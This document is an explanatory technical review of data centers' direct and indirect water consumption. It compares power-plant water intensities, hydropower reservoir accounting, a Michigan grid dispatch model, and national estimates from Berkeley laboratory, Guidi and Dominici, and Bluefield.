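The water consumption of solar power also depends on the technology. Photovoltaic panels, like wind turbines, generate electricity without steam, and they need water only for occasional washing. Concentrating solar plants use mirrors to produce steam, and those with cooling towers consume more water per kilowatt-hour than most coal plants. Capturing a coal plant's carbon dioxide also increases consumption, from 1.9 to 3.2 litres per kilowatt-hour for the efficient type, because the capture equipment needs energy and cooling. Moving to low-carbon electricity can therefore raise or lower a grid's water intensity, depending on the technologies chosen.

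### Consumption by technology

The table compares the medians and ranges in Macknick and colleagues with the averages that Alston and colleagues used for Michigan, which draw on recent data from individual plants. All figures are in litres consumed per kilowatt-hour generated. The Michigan averages do not separate plants by type of cooling, so each appears once, beside the nearest match.

| Technology and cooling | Review median (range) | Michigan average |
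|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, tower | 2.5 (2.2–3.2) | 2.5 |
| Nuclear, once-through | 1.0 (0.4–1.5) | |
| Coal, tower | 2.6 (1.8–4.2) | 2.0 |
| Coal, once-through | 0.9 (0.4–1.2) | |
| Coal with carbon capture, tower | 3.2 (3.1–3.4) | |
| Gas boiler and steam turbine, tower | 3.1 (2.5–4.4) | |
| Combined-cycle gas, tower | 0.8 (0.5–1.1) | 0.7 (all gas) |
| Combined-cycle gas, once-through | 0.4 (0.1–0.4) | |
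| Combined-cycle gas, dry | 0.01 (0–0.02) | |
| Simple gas turbine | not covered | 0 |
| Biomass steam plant, tower | 2.1 (1.8–3.7) | 1.3 (all biomass) |
| Concentrating solar trough, tower | 3.4 (2.7–4.2) | |
| Solar panels | under 0.01 (0–0.02) | 0.1 |
| Wind | 0 | 0 |
| Hydropower | 17 (5.4–68) | 0 |

In US units, the Michigan averages are about 671 gallons per megawatt-hour for nuclear, 524 for coal and 193 for gas. The nuclear figure nearly matches the review's median of 672 for plants with cooling towers. The coal figure is well below the review's general median of 687 but close to its medians for the two main designs, 479 and 493.

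This agreement is only partly reassuring. The US Energy Information Administration publishes monthly water data for generators above 100 megawatts, and Alston and colleagues filled gaps in those data with the median for the same technology. Macknick and colleagues had earlier warned that many plants reported figures to the agency that were far outside any plausible range. The medians in Macknick and colleagues' own study are based on few published estimates, often between two and eight, which they used without checking.

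The estimates for solar panels differ because of washing. An earlier version of the review, which the Michigan model cites, gave 26 gallons per megawatt-hour. Most operators no longer wash their panels, so the 2012 paper dropped the old washing estimates and gave 1 gallon per megawatt-hour. Both figures are negligible compared with a steam plant's water consumption.

Water consumption also varies with the weather, which averages don't show. The review cites older work in which annual consumption at otherwise similar fossil plants with cooling towers differed by almost 17% between US locations, and July consumption could be more than 16% above the annual figure. Old water intensity figures are also still in use. Masanet notes that the international standard for WUE, issued in 2022, gives example values published in 2002.

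All of these values count only water used at the power plant. For most technologies this leaves out little, but growing irrigated crops to burn in a biomass plant can take roughly 100 times as much water as cooling the plant. Estimates for geothermal plants also depend on which water is counted, because these plants mostly use the hot fluid they bring up from underground for cooling. Published estimates run as high as 15 litres per kWh, partly because many do not distinguish that fluid from fresh water. Macknick and colleagues exclude the underground fluid, and their median for one common design is 0.06 litres per kWh.

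### Evaporation from hydropower reservoirs

The water consumption attributed to hydropower is evaporation from the reservoir behind the dam. The turbines consume none, since all the water that enters them flows out below. The simplest way to calculate consumption per unit of electricity is to divide the reservoir's annual evaporation by the dam's annual generation. The review's hydropower figures come from studies that used this method, and they vary so widely that the review omits hydropower from its charts.

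Some of that range comes from physical differences between dams. A dam in a steep gorge can generate a lot of electricity from a small lake, while a low dam on flat land needs a wide one. *Analysis of Water Consumption Associated with Hydroelectric Power Generation*, an Argonne National Laboratory study by Lampert, Lee and colleagues, calculated evaporation for every hydropower reservoir in the United States. In its data, Calderwood dam in Tennessee has about one acre of reservoir for each gigawatt-hour it generates in a year, and Foote dam in Michigan has 73. The study's figures work out to 0.4 litres of water per kWh for Calderwood and 94 for Foote. Dams that use the river's natural flow without creating a reservoir consume almost no water.

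The rest of the range comes from two accounting choices.

Evaporation from a reservoir can be counted as gross or net. Gross evaporation is all the water that evaporates from the reservoir's surface. Net evaporation subtracts what the land lost through soil evaporation and plant transpiration before the dam flooded it. Lampert and colleagues estimated both by state. In Arizona, a reservoir loses 231 centimetres a year and the land would have lost 31, so net evaporation is 87% of gross. In Alabama, the reservoir loses 97 centimetres and the land would have lost 86, so net evaporation is only 11% of gross. In Maine, the land would have lost more than the reservoir does, so net evaporation is negative, and Lampert and colleagues set it to zero.

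Bakken et al. (2013) call the gross method over-simplistic and possibly biased. *Considering Hydrological Change in Reservoir Planning and Management* adds that it does not show how the dam changed the basin's water balance. *Net consumption method does not provide helpful insights regarding the blue water footprint of hydroelectricity* objects that a net figure no longer describes the water footprint of the electricity produced. This objection has some merit, because a crop's footprint usually includes all the irrigation water it transpires, with nothing subtracted for the grass that might have grown there instead. But people downstream of a dam lose only the increase in evaporation, so net evaporation is the better measure for comparing a reservoir with a cooling tower that also takes water from a river.

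**Sharing among uses.** Many hydropower reservoirs also store irrigation water, control floods or supply towns, so analysts must decide how much of the evaporation to attribute to electricity. One study of Lake Powell, on the Colorado River, used economic value to attribute 55% to hydropower, 24% to recreation, 19% to agriculture and 2% to municipal supply. An equal split among the four uses would give hydropower 25%. Lampert and colleagues found that reservoirs used only for hydropower consumed 10.2 gallons (39 litres) per kWh, while multipurpose reservoirs consumed 22.7 gallons. They assumed that power production also accounted for 10.2 gallons per kWh at the multipurpose reservoirs and attributed the rest to the other uses.

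The two choices compound, as Masanet illustrates with a 2016 US study by Emily Grubert. Assigning gross evaporation entirely to electricity gives 84 litres per kWh, while dividing net evaporation equally among all uses gives 4.32. Lampert and colleagues also divided net evaporation among uses, but their US average is 9.85 gallons (37 litres) per kWh, almost nine times Grubert's lower figure. The sharing rule probably explains only part of that gap. Lampert and colleagues used average evaporation rates for whole states, and a dam in the mountains of California can have a very different climate from the state's average.

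### Whether to count the reservoir at all

Alston and colleagues set hydropower's water intensity to zero. They reason that the measure should capture how water consumption changes when a plant generates more electricity, and that running a dam's turbines does not significantly change evaporation from its reservoir. That evaporation depends on the weather and the area of the lake. A coal plant, by contrast, evaporates more water with every extra kilowatt-hour and stops when it shuts down.

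The amount of water reaching a dam limits how much electricity it can generate in a year, and most dams already use nearly all the water they can. A new data center may change the hours at which a dam generates, but it doesn't increase the water available. Other plants therefore have to supply most of the added electricity over the year, and the data center adds the water those plants consume to generate it.

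The argument for counting reservoir evaporation as water use by hydropower is that many reservoirs exist partly to generate electricity. Revenue from electricity helped pay for many dams, and hydropower had the largest share of the economic value at Lake Powell. Lampert and colleagues note that on rivers where users already have claims to all the water, extra storage may reduce the region's supply. Assigning none of the evaporation to electricity customers leaves out this drawback of building the dam. Hogeboom et al. (2018) similarly criticize the International Energy Agency because its 2016 *World Energy Outlook* did not mention evaporation in connection with hydropower.

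The disagreement over hydropower's water consumption is partly about which question to answer. A value of zero or near zero is right for estimating how much more water a region will lose if a data center connects to a grid with existing dams. That value is wrong for dividing a region's present water consumption among all electricity customers, or for deciding whether to build a new dam to serve growing demand. For those purposes, net evaporation, with a stated rule for dividing it among the reservoir's uses, is easier to defend than gross evaporation, which attributes to electricity both water that would have evaporated anyway and losses from lakes that also serve farms and towns.

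The value chosen for hydropower's water consumption can determine whether a data center appears to consume more water on site or at power plants. Suppose a grid gets half its electricity from hydropower and half from combined-cycle gas plants with cooling towers, which consume 0.78 litres per kWh. The table shows indirect water use for the earlier starting case, with a PUE of 1.15 and a WUE of 0.4, under six published values for hydropower.

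| Value for hydropower | Litres per kWh of hydropower | Water intensity of the grid | Indirect use per kWh of IT electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, Alston and colleagues | 0 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Net, shared equally, in Masanet | 4.32 | 2.55 | 2.9 |
| Baseline in Guidi and Dominici | 8.0 | 4.39 | 5.0 |
| Median in Macknick and colleagues | 17 | 8.89 | 10 |
| Net, partly shared, Lampert and colleagues | 37 | 19 | 22 |
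| Gross, all to electricity, in Masanet | 84 | 42 | 49 |

For the same data center, dams and river, indirect water use barely exceeds direct use if hydropower is counted as consuming no water, but is more than 120 times direct use if the highest value for hydropower's water consumption is used.

The value of 8.0 comes from *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026), which maps water use for 472 sites. Guidi and Dominici call the convention contested and also ran their model with hydropower's water use set to zero, which lowered their national estimate of indirect use by 43%. They cite the 2012 review for the 8.0, but the review's median is about twice that.

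Their regional results suggest that the model used a higher value for hydropower than they state. In the area of the Grant County Public Utility District in Washington State, which gets most of its electricity from dams, they list 358 megawatts of data centers and 37.3 billion litres of indirect water use a year. At the 66% utilisation they assume, those sites would use 2.07 billion kWh a year, which puts the grid's water intensity at 18 litres per kWh. That figure is a weighted average of the factors for each power source, so it should not exceed the largest factor they list, which is 8.0. If the model had used 8.0 for hydropower, the 43% drop would have been smaller.

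That check was possible only because Guidi and Dominici published their factors and regional totals. Of the studies Masanet reviewed that estimated indirect use, 85% neither mentioned hydropower's contribution to their factors nor explained how they counted evaporation. Only three discussed how they divided evaporation among a reservoir's uses, and two of those did not specify whether they started from gross or net evaporation. Masanet gave this practice the lowest score of any he assessed and wants the field to adopt a common standard.

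### Turbine flow counted as withdrawal

Estimates of withdrawal can make hydropower look even more water-intensive. The World Resources Institute's *Guidance for Calculating Water Use Embedded in Purchased Electricity* gives companies withdrawal and consumption factors for electricity by country and, within the United States, by region. According to Masanet, its withdrawal factors for hydropower include all the water that passes through the turbines, even if that water flows downstream for others to use. As a result, withdrawal can be more than 1,000 times consumption in the same region.

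The physics of a dam explains the size of the number. A litre of water weighs one kilogram, and falling *h* metres releases 9.81 × *h* joules. If the turbine and generator turn 90% of this into electricity, the flow needed for one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules, is

$$\frac{3{,}600{,}000}{9.81 \times h \times 0.9} \text{ litres}$$

A hydroelectric plant with a drop of 100 metres passes about 4,100 litres of water through its turbines for each kilowatt-hour it generates. With a drop of 10 metres, it passes about 41,000 litres. Once-through nuclear plants have the highest median withdrawal of any thermoelectric plant type in the 2012 review, at 168 litres per kilowatt-hour.

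A plant with once-through cooling pumps water out of the river and returns it warmer. Hydropower turbines usually leave the water in the river at much the same temperature, although some dams divert it through a tunnel or canal and leave a stretch of riverbed nearly dry. The US Geological Survey defines withdrawal as water removed from the ground or diverted from a source, which fits these diversions much better than it fits flow through a turbine in the dam itself. Counting turbine flow as withdrawal also counts the same water repeatedly, so a litre that passes through the turbines of ten dams on its way to the sea adds ten litres to the total.

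## The University of Michigan model of where added demand takes water

Water consumption per kilowatt-hour varies widely by type of power plant, so an estimate of a data center's indirect water use depends on which plants the analyst assigns to it. Most studies assign it the average mix of power plants on its grid. Alston and colleagues instead modelled Michigan's grid to find the responding generators, the plants that raise their output when a new data center connects.

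### Average mix and responding generators

Grid operators must match supply to demand at every moment, and they generally use the plants that are cheapest to run first. Wind farms, solar farms and nuclear plants normally produce all they can, so they cannot produce more for a new data center. The extra electricity comes from plants with spare capacity, which usually burn gas or coal.

A hypothetical grid has 3,000 megawatts (MW) of nuclear plants, 6,000 MW of gas and 3,000 MW of coal, which operators use in that order. The plants consume 2.5, 0.7 and 2.0 litres of water per kWh respectively, the Michigan averages given earlier. The table shows the effect of starting up a 1,000 MW data center at two different times, with water intensities in litres per kWh.

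| Time | Plants running before | Average intensity before | Plants that respond | Their intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring night | Nuclear 3,000 MW, gas 5,000 MW | 1.4 | Gas | 0.7 |
| Summer afternoon | Nuclear 3,000 MW, gas 6,000 MW, coal 500 MW | 1.3 | Coal | 2.0 |

The average is twice the true addition to water consumption on the spring night and about a third too low on the summer afternoon. It barely changes between the two times because the nuclear plants dominate it, and they consume the same amount of water whether or not the data center exists.

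The average also spreads the data center's water consumption over every plant on the grid, including the nuclear plants, even though all of the increase occurs at the gas or coal plants.

Siddik, Shehabi and colleagues developed a detailed version of the average method in *Spatially and Temporally Detailed Water and Carbon Footprints of U.S. Electricity Generation*. They estimated the hourly mix for each US balancing authority, the organisation that balances supply and demand in one part of the grid, and traced the electricity these authorities trade. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* used this approach to estimate the water intensity of US data centers' electricity at 4.52 litres per kWh. Hourly detail does not solve the problem, though, because the hourly mix on the summer afternoon in the table still gives 1.3.

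As with hydropower, the right figure depends on the question. An average mix is a reasonable way to divide existing water consumption among customers, but estimating the increase from a new customer requires modeling the grid with and without that customer.

### Dispatch with and without the data center

Alston and colleagues first calculate the data center's total electricity and direct water use from PUE and WUE in the usual way. Both ratios come from the Berkeley laboratory's report, which simulated the main cooling systems using data from 965 US weather stations.

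The next step is dispatch, the hourly choice of which plants run. For every hour of a year, an optimisation program sets each generator's output to meet Michigan's demand at the lowest total cost, within the limits of the plants and transmission lines. Wind and solar cost nothing to run, hydropower costs $15 per megawatt-hour, nuclear and gas $23, coal $41, biomass $45 and petroleum $90. Hourly weather limits wind and solar output. Nuclear plants must run at 95% of capacity or more, and the other plants can drop to zero.

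They run the year once without the data center and once with it. Subtracting one from the other gives each generator's change in output, and the added water follows:

$$\text{indirect water} = \sum_{\text{generators}} (\text{output with} - \text{output without}) \times \text{water intensity}$$

The model uses a water intensity specific to each generator and month wherever federal data allow. A nuclear plant that runs at full output in both cases adds nothing to the sum, however much water it consumes.

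The last step places the water in subbasins. Alston and colleagues assign each data center and generator to the subbasin it stands in, then calculate depletion for each month:

$$\text{depletion} = \frac{\text{consumption}}{\text{consumption} + \text{water still available}}$$

If existing users consume 4 million cubic metres in a month and 96 million remain, depletion is 4% of the 100 million total. A power plant that consumes another 2 million raises it to 6%. The total stays at 100 million because the plant's consumption comes out of the 96 million that remained. Baseline consumption and availability come from US Geological Survey models.

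### Three cooling designs for one data center

Scenario 1 is a hypothetical data center in Oakland County, in southeast Michigan, whose IT equipment draws a constant 200 MW. Alston and colleagues modeled it with three cooling designs. Water use is in millions of cubic metres a year.

| Cooling design | Electricity (billion kWh) | Direct | Indirect | Total | Indirect share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
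| Water-cooled chiller | 3.08 | 6.45 | 4.48 | 10.93 | 41.0% |
| Hybrid: outside air or water-cooled chiller | 2.76 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 7.19 | 55.4% |
| Air-cooled chiller | 4.06 | 0.21 | 5.91 | 6.12 | 96.6% |

Replacing the water-cooled chiller with an air-cooled one raised both electricity use and indirect water use by 32%. It still cut total water use by 44%, because the site saved 6.24 million cubic metres and the power plants consumed only 1.43 million more. In *Unlikely opportunities for water progress in raging data center debate*, a commentary on Michigan's data centers, Shriberg (2026) warned that saving water on site typically means "using far more water" off site if the power comes from fossil fuels or nuclear plants. In this scenario, the added consumption at power plants offset less than a quarter of the water saved on site.

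These figures assume inefficient data centers. Two hundred megawatts for a year is 1.75 billion kWh, so the table implies a PUE of 1.76 and a WUE of about 3.7 litres per kWh for the water-cooled design, and a PUE of 2.32 for the air-cooled one. Alston and colleagues deliberately used the upper ends of the Berkeley laboratory's ranges for midsize data centers, which represent inefficient sites in hot, humid climates. Michigan is cool, and a new 200 MW site would probably be far more efficient. Data Center Post, a trade publication, reports an average PUE in 2025 of 1.38 for companies that provide data center space and about 1.21 for the largest cloud operators.

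These worst-case inputs inflate the volumes much more than the percentages. With the PUE and WUE values from the earlier Phoenix example and Scenario 1's water intensity of 1.45 litres per kWh, the same switch would cut total water use by 41%, from 3.5 to 2.1 litres per kWh of IT electricity. That percentage is close to the published 44%, but the water-cooled design's 3.5 litres is little more than half of the 6.2 litres in Scenario 1. Indirect use would rise by 20% instead of 32%.

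The hybrid design probably does worse in the model than it would in practice. It cools with outside air only on days when the average temperature is at most 27 °C and the average relative humidity is at most 70%. Michigan's winter air often has high relative humidity, so the design used outside air on only 3% of days in December, compared with 68% in May and 25% over the year. But cold air holds very little water vapor, and operators can lower its relative humidity by mixing it with warm air returning from the servers. Warming air from 0 °C to 20 °C lowers its relative humidity from 90% to about 24%. Alston and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed thresholds don't account for this.

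The share of days on which the hybrid design uses outside air affects the ranking. If the design consumes almost no water on those days, raising their share from a quarter to a half would cut its direct water use to about 2.1 million cubic metres. Its total water use would then match the air-cooled design's, even before counting the electricity it would save.

### The three proposed sites

Scenario 2 models three large data centers proposed in Michigan, with maximum demands of 2,700, 1,400 and 525 MW. Their combined 4,625 MW equals about 14% of the state's installed generating capacity. With an hourly load profile meant to resemble that of a large AI data center, the sites buy 36.2 billion kWh a year, an average load of 89% of their maximum.

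Their direct use comes to 70.7 million cubic metres a year, about 18.7 billion gallons. Their indirect use is 53.4 million cubic metres, about 14 billion gallons, or 43% of the total. Woody and Chediak reported only the indirect use.

By the earlier test, direct use is larger because WUE divided by PUE is 1.95 litres per kWh, which exceeds the 1.47 that the responding generators consumed. If Alston and colleagues had used the Berkeley laboratory's figure of 4.52, indirect use would have been 164 million cubic metres, or 70% of the total. Much of the difference between 1.47 and 4.52 probably comes from reservoir evaporation, which the laboratory's figure includes, rather than from the choice between average and responding plants.

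The cooling system is also an assumption, because the developers' designs are not known. Alston and colleagues gave all three sites liquid-cooled servers with cooling towers, water-cooled chillers and median efficiencies. They call the scenario illustrative and say it does not assess any specific project. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that the largest operators' data centers, many of which cool mainly with outside air, had an average WUE of only 0.32 in 2023. At that WUE and a PUE of 1.2, the three sites would consume about 10 million cubic metres directly, and 85% of their total water consumption would be indirect.

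The direct figure also looks too high on physical grounds. Removing a kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation takes about 1.5 litres of water, so the sites could evaporate at most that much for each kilowatt-hour they buy, except in weather so hot and dry that the towers also cool the passing air. For 36.2 billion kWh, the limit is 54 million cubic metres, and the published figure is almost a third higher.

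The most likely explanation is that the laboratory's WUE includes blowdown. Alston and colleagues count all of WUE as consumption, although blowdown usually goes to a sewer and returns to a river or lake after treatment. Without blowdown, direct consumption would be no more than 54 million cubic metres, almost the same as the power plants' 53.4 million. Michigan's cool weather would reduce direct consumption further, so indirect use may be slightly larger than direct use even at these sites.

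The same limit applies to Scenario 1, where it reduces the water-cooled design's direct use from 6.45 to 4.6 million cubic metres and the saving from air cooling from 44% to 32%.

It also gives a rule for other places. Outside hot, dry regions, if generating a data center's electricity consumes more than about 1.5 litres of water per kWh, the power plants will consume more water than the data center does on site, even if it removes all its heat by evaporation.

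### Which plants respond

Indirect water intensity was nearly the same in every case, at 1.44 to 1.47 litres per kWh over the year, although the sites in Scenario 2 buy about twelve times as much electricity as the water-cooled data center in Scenario 1. The intensity varied by about 50% from month to month. For the water-cooled design, indirect use was substantially higher in July than in June, even though the data center's electricity demand was constant. Statewide electricity demand is high in late summer, so cheaper plants have less spare capacity and the data center's electricity comes from plants that consume more water.

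Average mixes vary too. *ThirstyFLOPS* (2025), a study of supercomputers' water use, found that water consumption in electricity generation can vary by more than 50% over time, and that on-site water consumption for cooling varies even more. Alston and colleagues kept WUE constant through the year for the two designs that use a single kind of chiller. A real tower evaporates more water in summer, so the water-cooled design's direct use would be higher in summer than the model shows, and lower in winter.

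Different mixes of gas and coal could produce the annual figure of 1.47. If only average gas and coal plants responded, coal would have to supply about 60% of the added electricity. But the 0.7 litres per kWh for gas is a simple average over plants, including turbines that consume no water. Coal's share would be much lower if the responding gas plants included many old steam boilers, which can consume more than 3 litres per kWh.

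The model gives all gas plants the same running cost of $23 per megawatt-hour, so cost cannot determine whether an efficient combined-cycle plant, an old boiler or a simple turbine meets the added demand. On a real grid, combined-cycle plants usually run first because they burn less fuel, and they consume about 0.8 litres of water per kWh with a cooling tower. Equal costs could therefore make the water estimate too high or too low, and they make the location of the added consumption partly arbitrary.

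Counting hydropower's water use as zero, the disputed choice described earlier, has little effect here. The model's hydroelectric plants run near full capacity all year with or without the data center, so their output barely changes. Assigning them a higher water intensity would add little to the data center's estimated water use.

How the model operates those plants is a bigger problem. Most of Michigan's 2,327 MW of hydropower capacity is a pumped-storage plant at Ludington, which uses grid electricity to pump water uphill and later generates less electricity than it used. Alston and colleagues let pumped storage generate up to its full capacity, as a gas plant would. If all the hydropower capacity ran year-round, it would supply about 20 billion kWh, more than half of what the three data centers buy. In reality, other plants would have to supply most of that electricity, which would leave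 less spare gas capacity and require coal more often. This error, and the assumption that plants never break down or close for maintenance, probably make the estimate of indirect water use too low.

The model also omits Michigan's connections to other states. Power flows across state lines on the real grid, and Siddik and colleagues built their estimates around such transfers. Some of the plants that increase output to supply a Michigan data center may be in Ohio or Indiana. Leaving them out assigns too much of the added water consumption to Michigan's subbasins, but the effect on the total depends on whether those plants consume more or less water than the Michigan plants that replace them in the model.

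Another limitation is that Alston and colleagues add 4,625 MW of demand to the plants installed in 2024, as if nobody would build or close a plant in response. *Long-run Marginal Emission Rates for Electricity* (Gagnon, Cowiestoll and Schwarz) calls this a short-run estimate and recommends long-run rates, which include construction and retirement, for changes in demand that last many years. *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid* (Gagnon and Cole, 2022) found that a long-run rate predicted the effect of new demand on emissions better than either a short-run rate or a grid average. That study covered emissions, not water, but both depend on which plants run.

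Assuming a fixed fleet probably makes the estimate of Michigan's indirect water use too high in later years. State law requires utilities to get 50% of their power from renewable sources in 2030 and sets a clean energy standard of 80% in 2035 and 100% in 2040, according to the University of Michigan's *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026). If utilities meet the data centers' demand with new wind and solar farms, the added water per kilowatt-hour will fall well below 1.47 litres. New nuclear plants with cooling towers would raise it, as would keeping coal plants open longer.

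### Depletion near the sites and far from them

The proposed sites for the three data centers are in two subbasins in southeast Michigan. Annual depletion rises by 6.74 percentage points in one and 2.58 in the other, almost entirely because of direct use. The other six of the eight subbasins with the largest increases contain none of the three data centers, and all of their increase comes from power plants. The four most affected of those six are in different parts of the state, and their depletion rises by 0.81 to 1.5 points.

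One of them shows why the size of an increase is not enough to judge its importance. Existing users already consumed 4.4% of its renewable water, a higher share than in most of the others. An increase of 1.48 percentage points, the third largest of the eight, brings the total to 5.9%, the second highest. Depletion there rises most from July to September, when less water is available and the responding generators consume more per kilowatt-hour, so an annual average understates the effect in those months.

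People in that subbasin would have no reason to take part in a zoning hearing for a data center on the other side of the state. The University of Michigan guide likewise tells local governments that indirect water use rarely occurs in the community that hosts the data center.

Alston and colleagues then moved the same three loads to hypothetical sites in west, central and southeast Michigan. The largest increase in any subbasin dropped from 6.74 to 2.78 points because the direct use was spread across more than two subbasins. Total water hardly changed, rising from 124.11 million to 124.13 million cubic metres. They caution that spreading data centers out isn't automatically better, since a new location may already have less water to spare.

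The drop in the largest increase is credible because it requires little more than dividing the same volume among more places. The total stays constant mostly because of the model's assumptions. Every site has the same cooling system, efficiency and load profile, so direct use cannot change with location. Indirect use can hardly change either, because the modeled lines have enough capacity for almost any plant in the state to serve a data center anywhere in it. The model reduces Michigan's grid to four regions joined by four lines, and Alston and colleagues set each line's limit at 6,000 MW specifically to keep congestion from dominating the results.

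On a congested grid, a data center would depend more on plants in its own area, and moving it could change how much water it uses indirectly and which subbasins lose that water. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025) found that a large simulation with many grid locations was critical for estimating how data centers change carbon emissions. Alston and colleagues say their four regions limit what they can conclude about where the water goes, and they are working on a more detailed grid.

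The depletion figures can also be wrong because a plant's location doesn't always indicate its water source. Michigan's two nuclear plants, Cook and Fermi, draw their cooling water from Lake Michigan and Lake Erie, and a data center near Detroit could buy city water that comes from the Great Lakes system. Attributing this consumption to streams in the local subbasin overstates their depletion, in some cases by the whole amount. Alston and colleagues mention the possibility but had no data linking water users to their sources.

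Two other choices cause the model to understate depletion. The water data are from 2019, an exceptionally wet year in Michigan, and the same consumption would take a larger share of the available water in a dry year. The model also counts added consumption only in the subbasin where it occurs, even though the baseline for each subbasin includes upstream consumption, so it leaves out any loss to users downstream.

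## National estimates and why they differ

No meter records how much of a power plant's water goes to serving data centers, so every national total has to be calculated. Published totals for the indirect water use of US data centers range from 54 billion to 3.4 trillion gallons a year. Most of the range comes from differences in how much water analysts assumed was used per kilowatt-hour, which can be found by dividing each total by the electricity use it covers.

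### The 12-to-1 ratio

The most widely quoted figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which estimated that US data centers consumed 66 billion litres (17 billion gallons) of water directly in 2023 and nearly 800 billion litres (211 billion gallons) indirectly. A chart in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Center for Water Policy talks about the extreme amounts of water* shows these as 7.5% and 92.5% of the total. The 12-to-1 ratio of indirect to direct use that ITIF quotes comes from the same two figures.

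The laboratory used shipments of servers, storage and network equipment to estimate how much electricity the installed machines use, then applied simulated PUE and WUE values for each type of data center. That gave 176 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 176 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), of electricity. To estimate indirect water use, it relied on the average generation mix of each balancing authority. The average for data centers was 4.52 litres per kWh, slightly above the 4.35 for all US electricity, which gives a total of 796 billion litres.

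The direct figure is harder to reproduce. The laboratory gives an average WUE of just over 0.36 litres per kWh and an average PUE of 1.4. At that PUE, IT equipment would have used about 126 of the 176 TWh, and direct water use would be 45 billion litres instead of the published 66 billion. Multiplying 0.36 by the full 176 TWh gives 63 billion, which is much closer. The published average may therefore be water per kWh of total electricity, in which case the true WUE, which counts only IT electricity, is about 0.52. If the published WUE is right and the volume is wrong, the ratio of indirect to direct use is nearer 18 than 12.

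The simulations may also understate direct use at the largest sites. For a common design that cools mostly with outside air, some operators report a WUE of 0.1 to 0.3, much higher than the laboratory's simulated values. Using 0.2 for that design would raise the laboratory's average WUE for the largest operators from 0.32 to 0.40.

These uncertainties are small compared with the one about hydropower. The laboratory counts evaporation from hydropower reservoirs as consumption but refers readers to a paper by Siddik and colleagues for the method. In its own account, it doesn't state whether the evaporation is gross or net, or how much of it is attributed to electricity. Masanet gave its explanation of the method the lowest possible score.

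A rough calculation suggests that evaporation from reservoirs probably accounts for between three fifths and three quarters of the 211 billion gallons. Hydropower supplies about 6% of US electricity, and Guidi and Dominici estimate that all the other sources together contribute about 1.1 litres to each kilowatt-hour. To reach the national average of 4.35 litres, hydropower has to contribute the remaining 3.25, or about three quarters. That is about 54 litres for each kilowatt-hour that dams generate (3.25 ÷ 0.06), which lies between the 37 litres in Lampert and colleagues and the 84 litres that results from assigning all gross evaporation to electricity. If the other sources contributed half as much again, hydropower would still contribute about three fifths of the average, or 45 litres for each kilowatt-hour that dams generate.

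### The same electricity with less water

Guidi and Dominici based their estimate on 472 individual hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that cloud companies use, with a combined capacity of 20,041 megawatts in the year to March 2026. They assumed that the sites draw 66% of that capacity on average, or 116 TWh a year. With a PUE of 1.25 and a WUE of 0.8, direct water use is 74 billion litres.

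The indirect estimate combines the average generation mix of each balancing authority with a single water factor for each fuel: 1.9 litres per kWh for coal, 0.7 for gas, 2.5 for nuclear and 8.0 for hydropower. The result is 226 billion litres, three times direct use. With hydropower's water factor set to zero, it is 128 billion litres, 1.7 times direct use.

The estimate of direct water use is less reliable than the estimate of indirect use because, without measurements for individual sites, it applies the same WUE to all 472. Across scenarios that vary WUE from 0.2 to 1.5, along with utilisation and PUE, the indirect share ranges from 92% to 65%. At the Berkeley laboratory's WUE of 0.32 for large operators, direct use would be only 30 billion litres, and the ratio of indirect to direct use would rise to 7.6 with hydropower and 4.3 without it.

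Guidi and Dominici check their figure of 74 billion litres against the direct consumption reported by Google, Microsoft and Meta, which totals about 25 billion litres. They call the two figures broadly consistent once the reported total is scaled up to all the sites. The figures match only if the three companies account for about a third of the capacity, and the study does not give their share. If they account for half, the scaled total is 50 billion litres.

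A third national estimate comes from Bluefield Research, a firm that sells analysis of water markets. According to WaterTech Online's *The Water-Energy Nexus*, Bluefield puts indirect consumption at about 54 billion gallons (204 billion litres) a year, and on-site consumption at less than 20 billion gallons. Water Finance & Management's *Which component of data centers presents the most risk for water?* dates the indirect figure to 2025. Only buyers can see Bluefield's full method, and Masanet excluded market reports of this kind from his review for that reason.

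In the Berkeley laboratory's newer work, Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh of electricity in 2024. Dividing Bluefield's total of 204 billion litres by that figure gives about 1.06 litres per kWh. The true value is probably lower, because Bluefield's total is for 2025, when data centers used more electricity.

| Estimate | Electricity (TWh) | Indirect use (billion litres) | Litres per kWh |
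|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, all data centers, 2023 | 176 | 796 | 4.52 |
| Guidi and Dominici, 472 large sites | 116 | 226 | 1.95 |
| Guidi and Dominici, hydropower at zero | 116 | 128 | 1.11 |
| Bluefield, all data centers, 2025 | 192 (2024) | 204 | about 1.1 |

Applying the lower intensities to the Berkeley laboratory's 176 TWh reduces its ratio of indirect to direct water use. At 1.95 litres per kWh, indirect use is 343 billion litres, 5.2 times direct use. At 1.11 litres per kWh, it is 195 billion litres, 3 times direct use.

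That last volume is 52 billion gallons, almost the same as Bluefield's 54 billion. The laboratory's total is four times Bluefield's, but the two are compatible if Bluefield counted only the water that evaporates at power plants and the laboratory also counted evaporation from reservoirs.

The 3-to-1 ratio is the better guide to how much water consumption a new data center adds, because new demand does not raise evaporation from existing reservoirs. It is still based on the average mix of plants. The ratio would be about 4 to 1 at the 1.47 litres per kWh of Michigan's responding generators. The 12-to-1 ratio is useful for deciding how much of the country's existing consumption, reservoirs included, to assign to data centers.

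### Two maps instead of one

Guidi and Dominici focused more on where direct and indirect water use occur than on the national total. They assigned direct use to river basins and indirect use to balancing authorities. Three of the 24 authorities that host the sites account for 59% of indirect use. Direct use is more spread out, with the top 16 of the 85 host basins accounting for 51%. The hotspots for direct use are mostly in the western and south-central states, in basins where water is already scarce, while many of those for indirect use are in the East.

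*Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026), a summary of the work from Harvard's Salata Institute, concludes that some places need better cooling systems, reclaimed water and drought plans, while others need electricity that takes less water to generate.

The eastern pattern results partly from how hotspots are defined. A region can be in the strictest class of indirect hotspot only if coal and gas supply more than half of its electricity, so a region that runs mainly on hydropower cannot qualify, however much water the model assigns to it.

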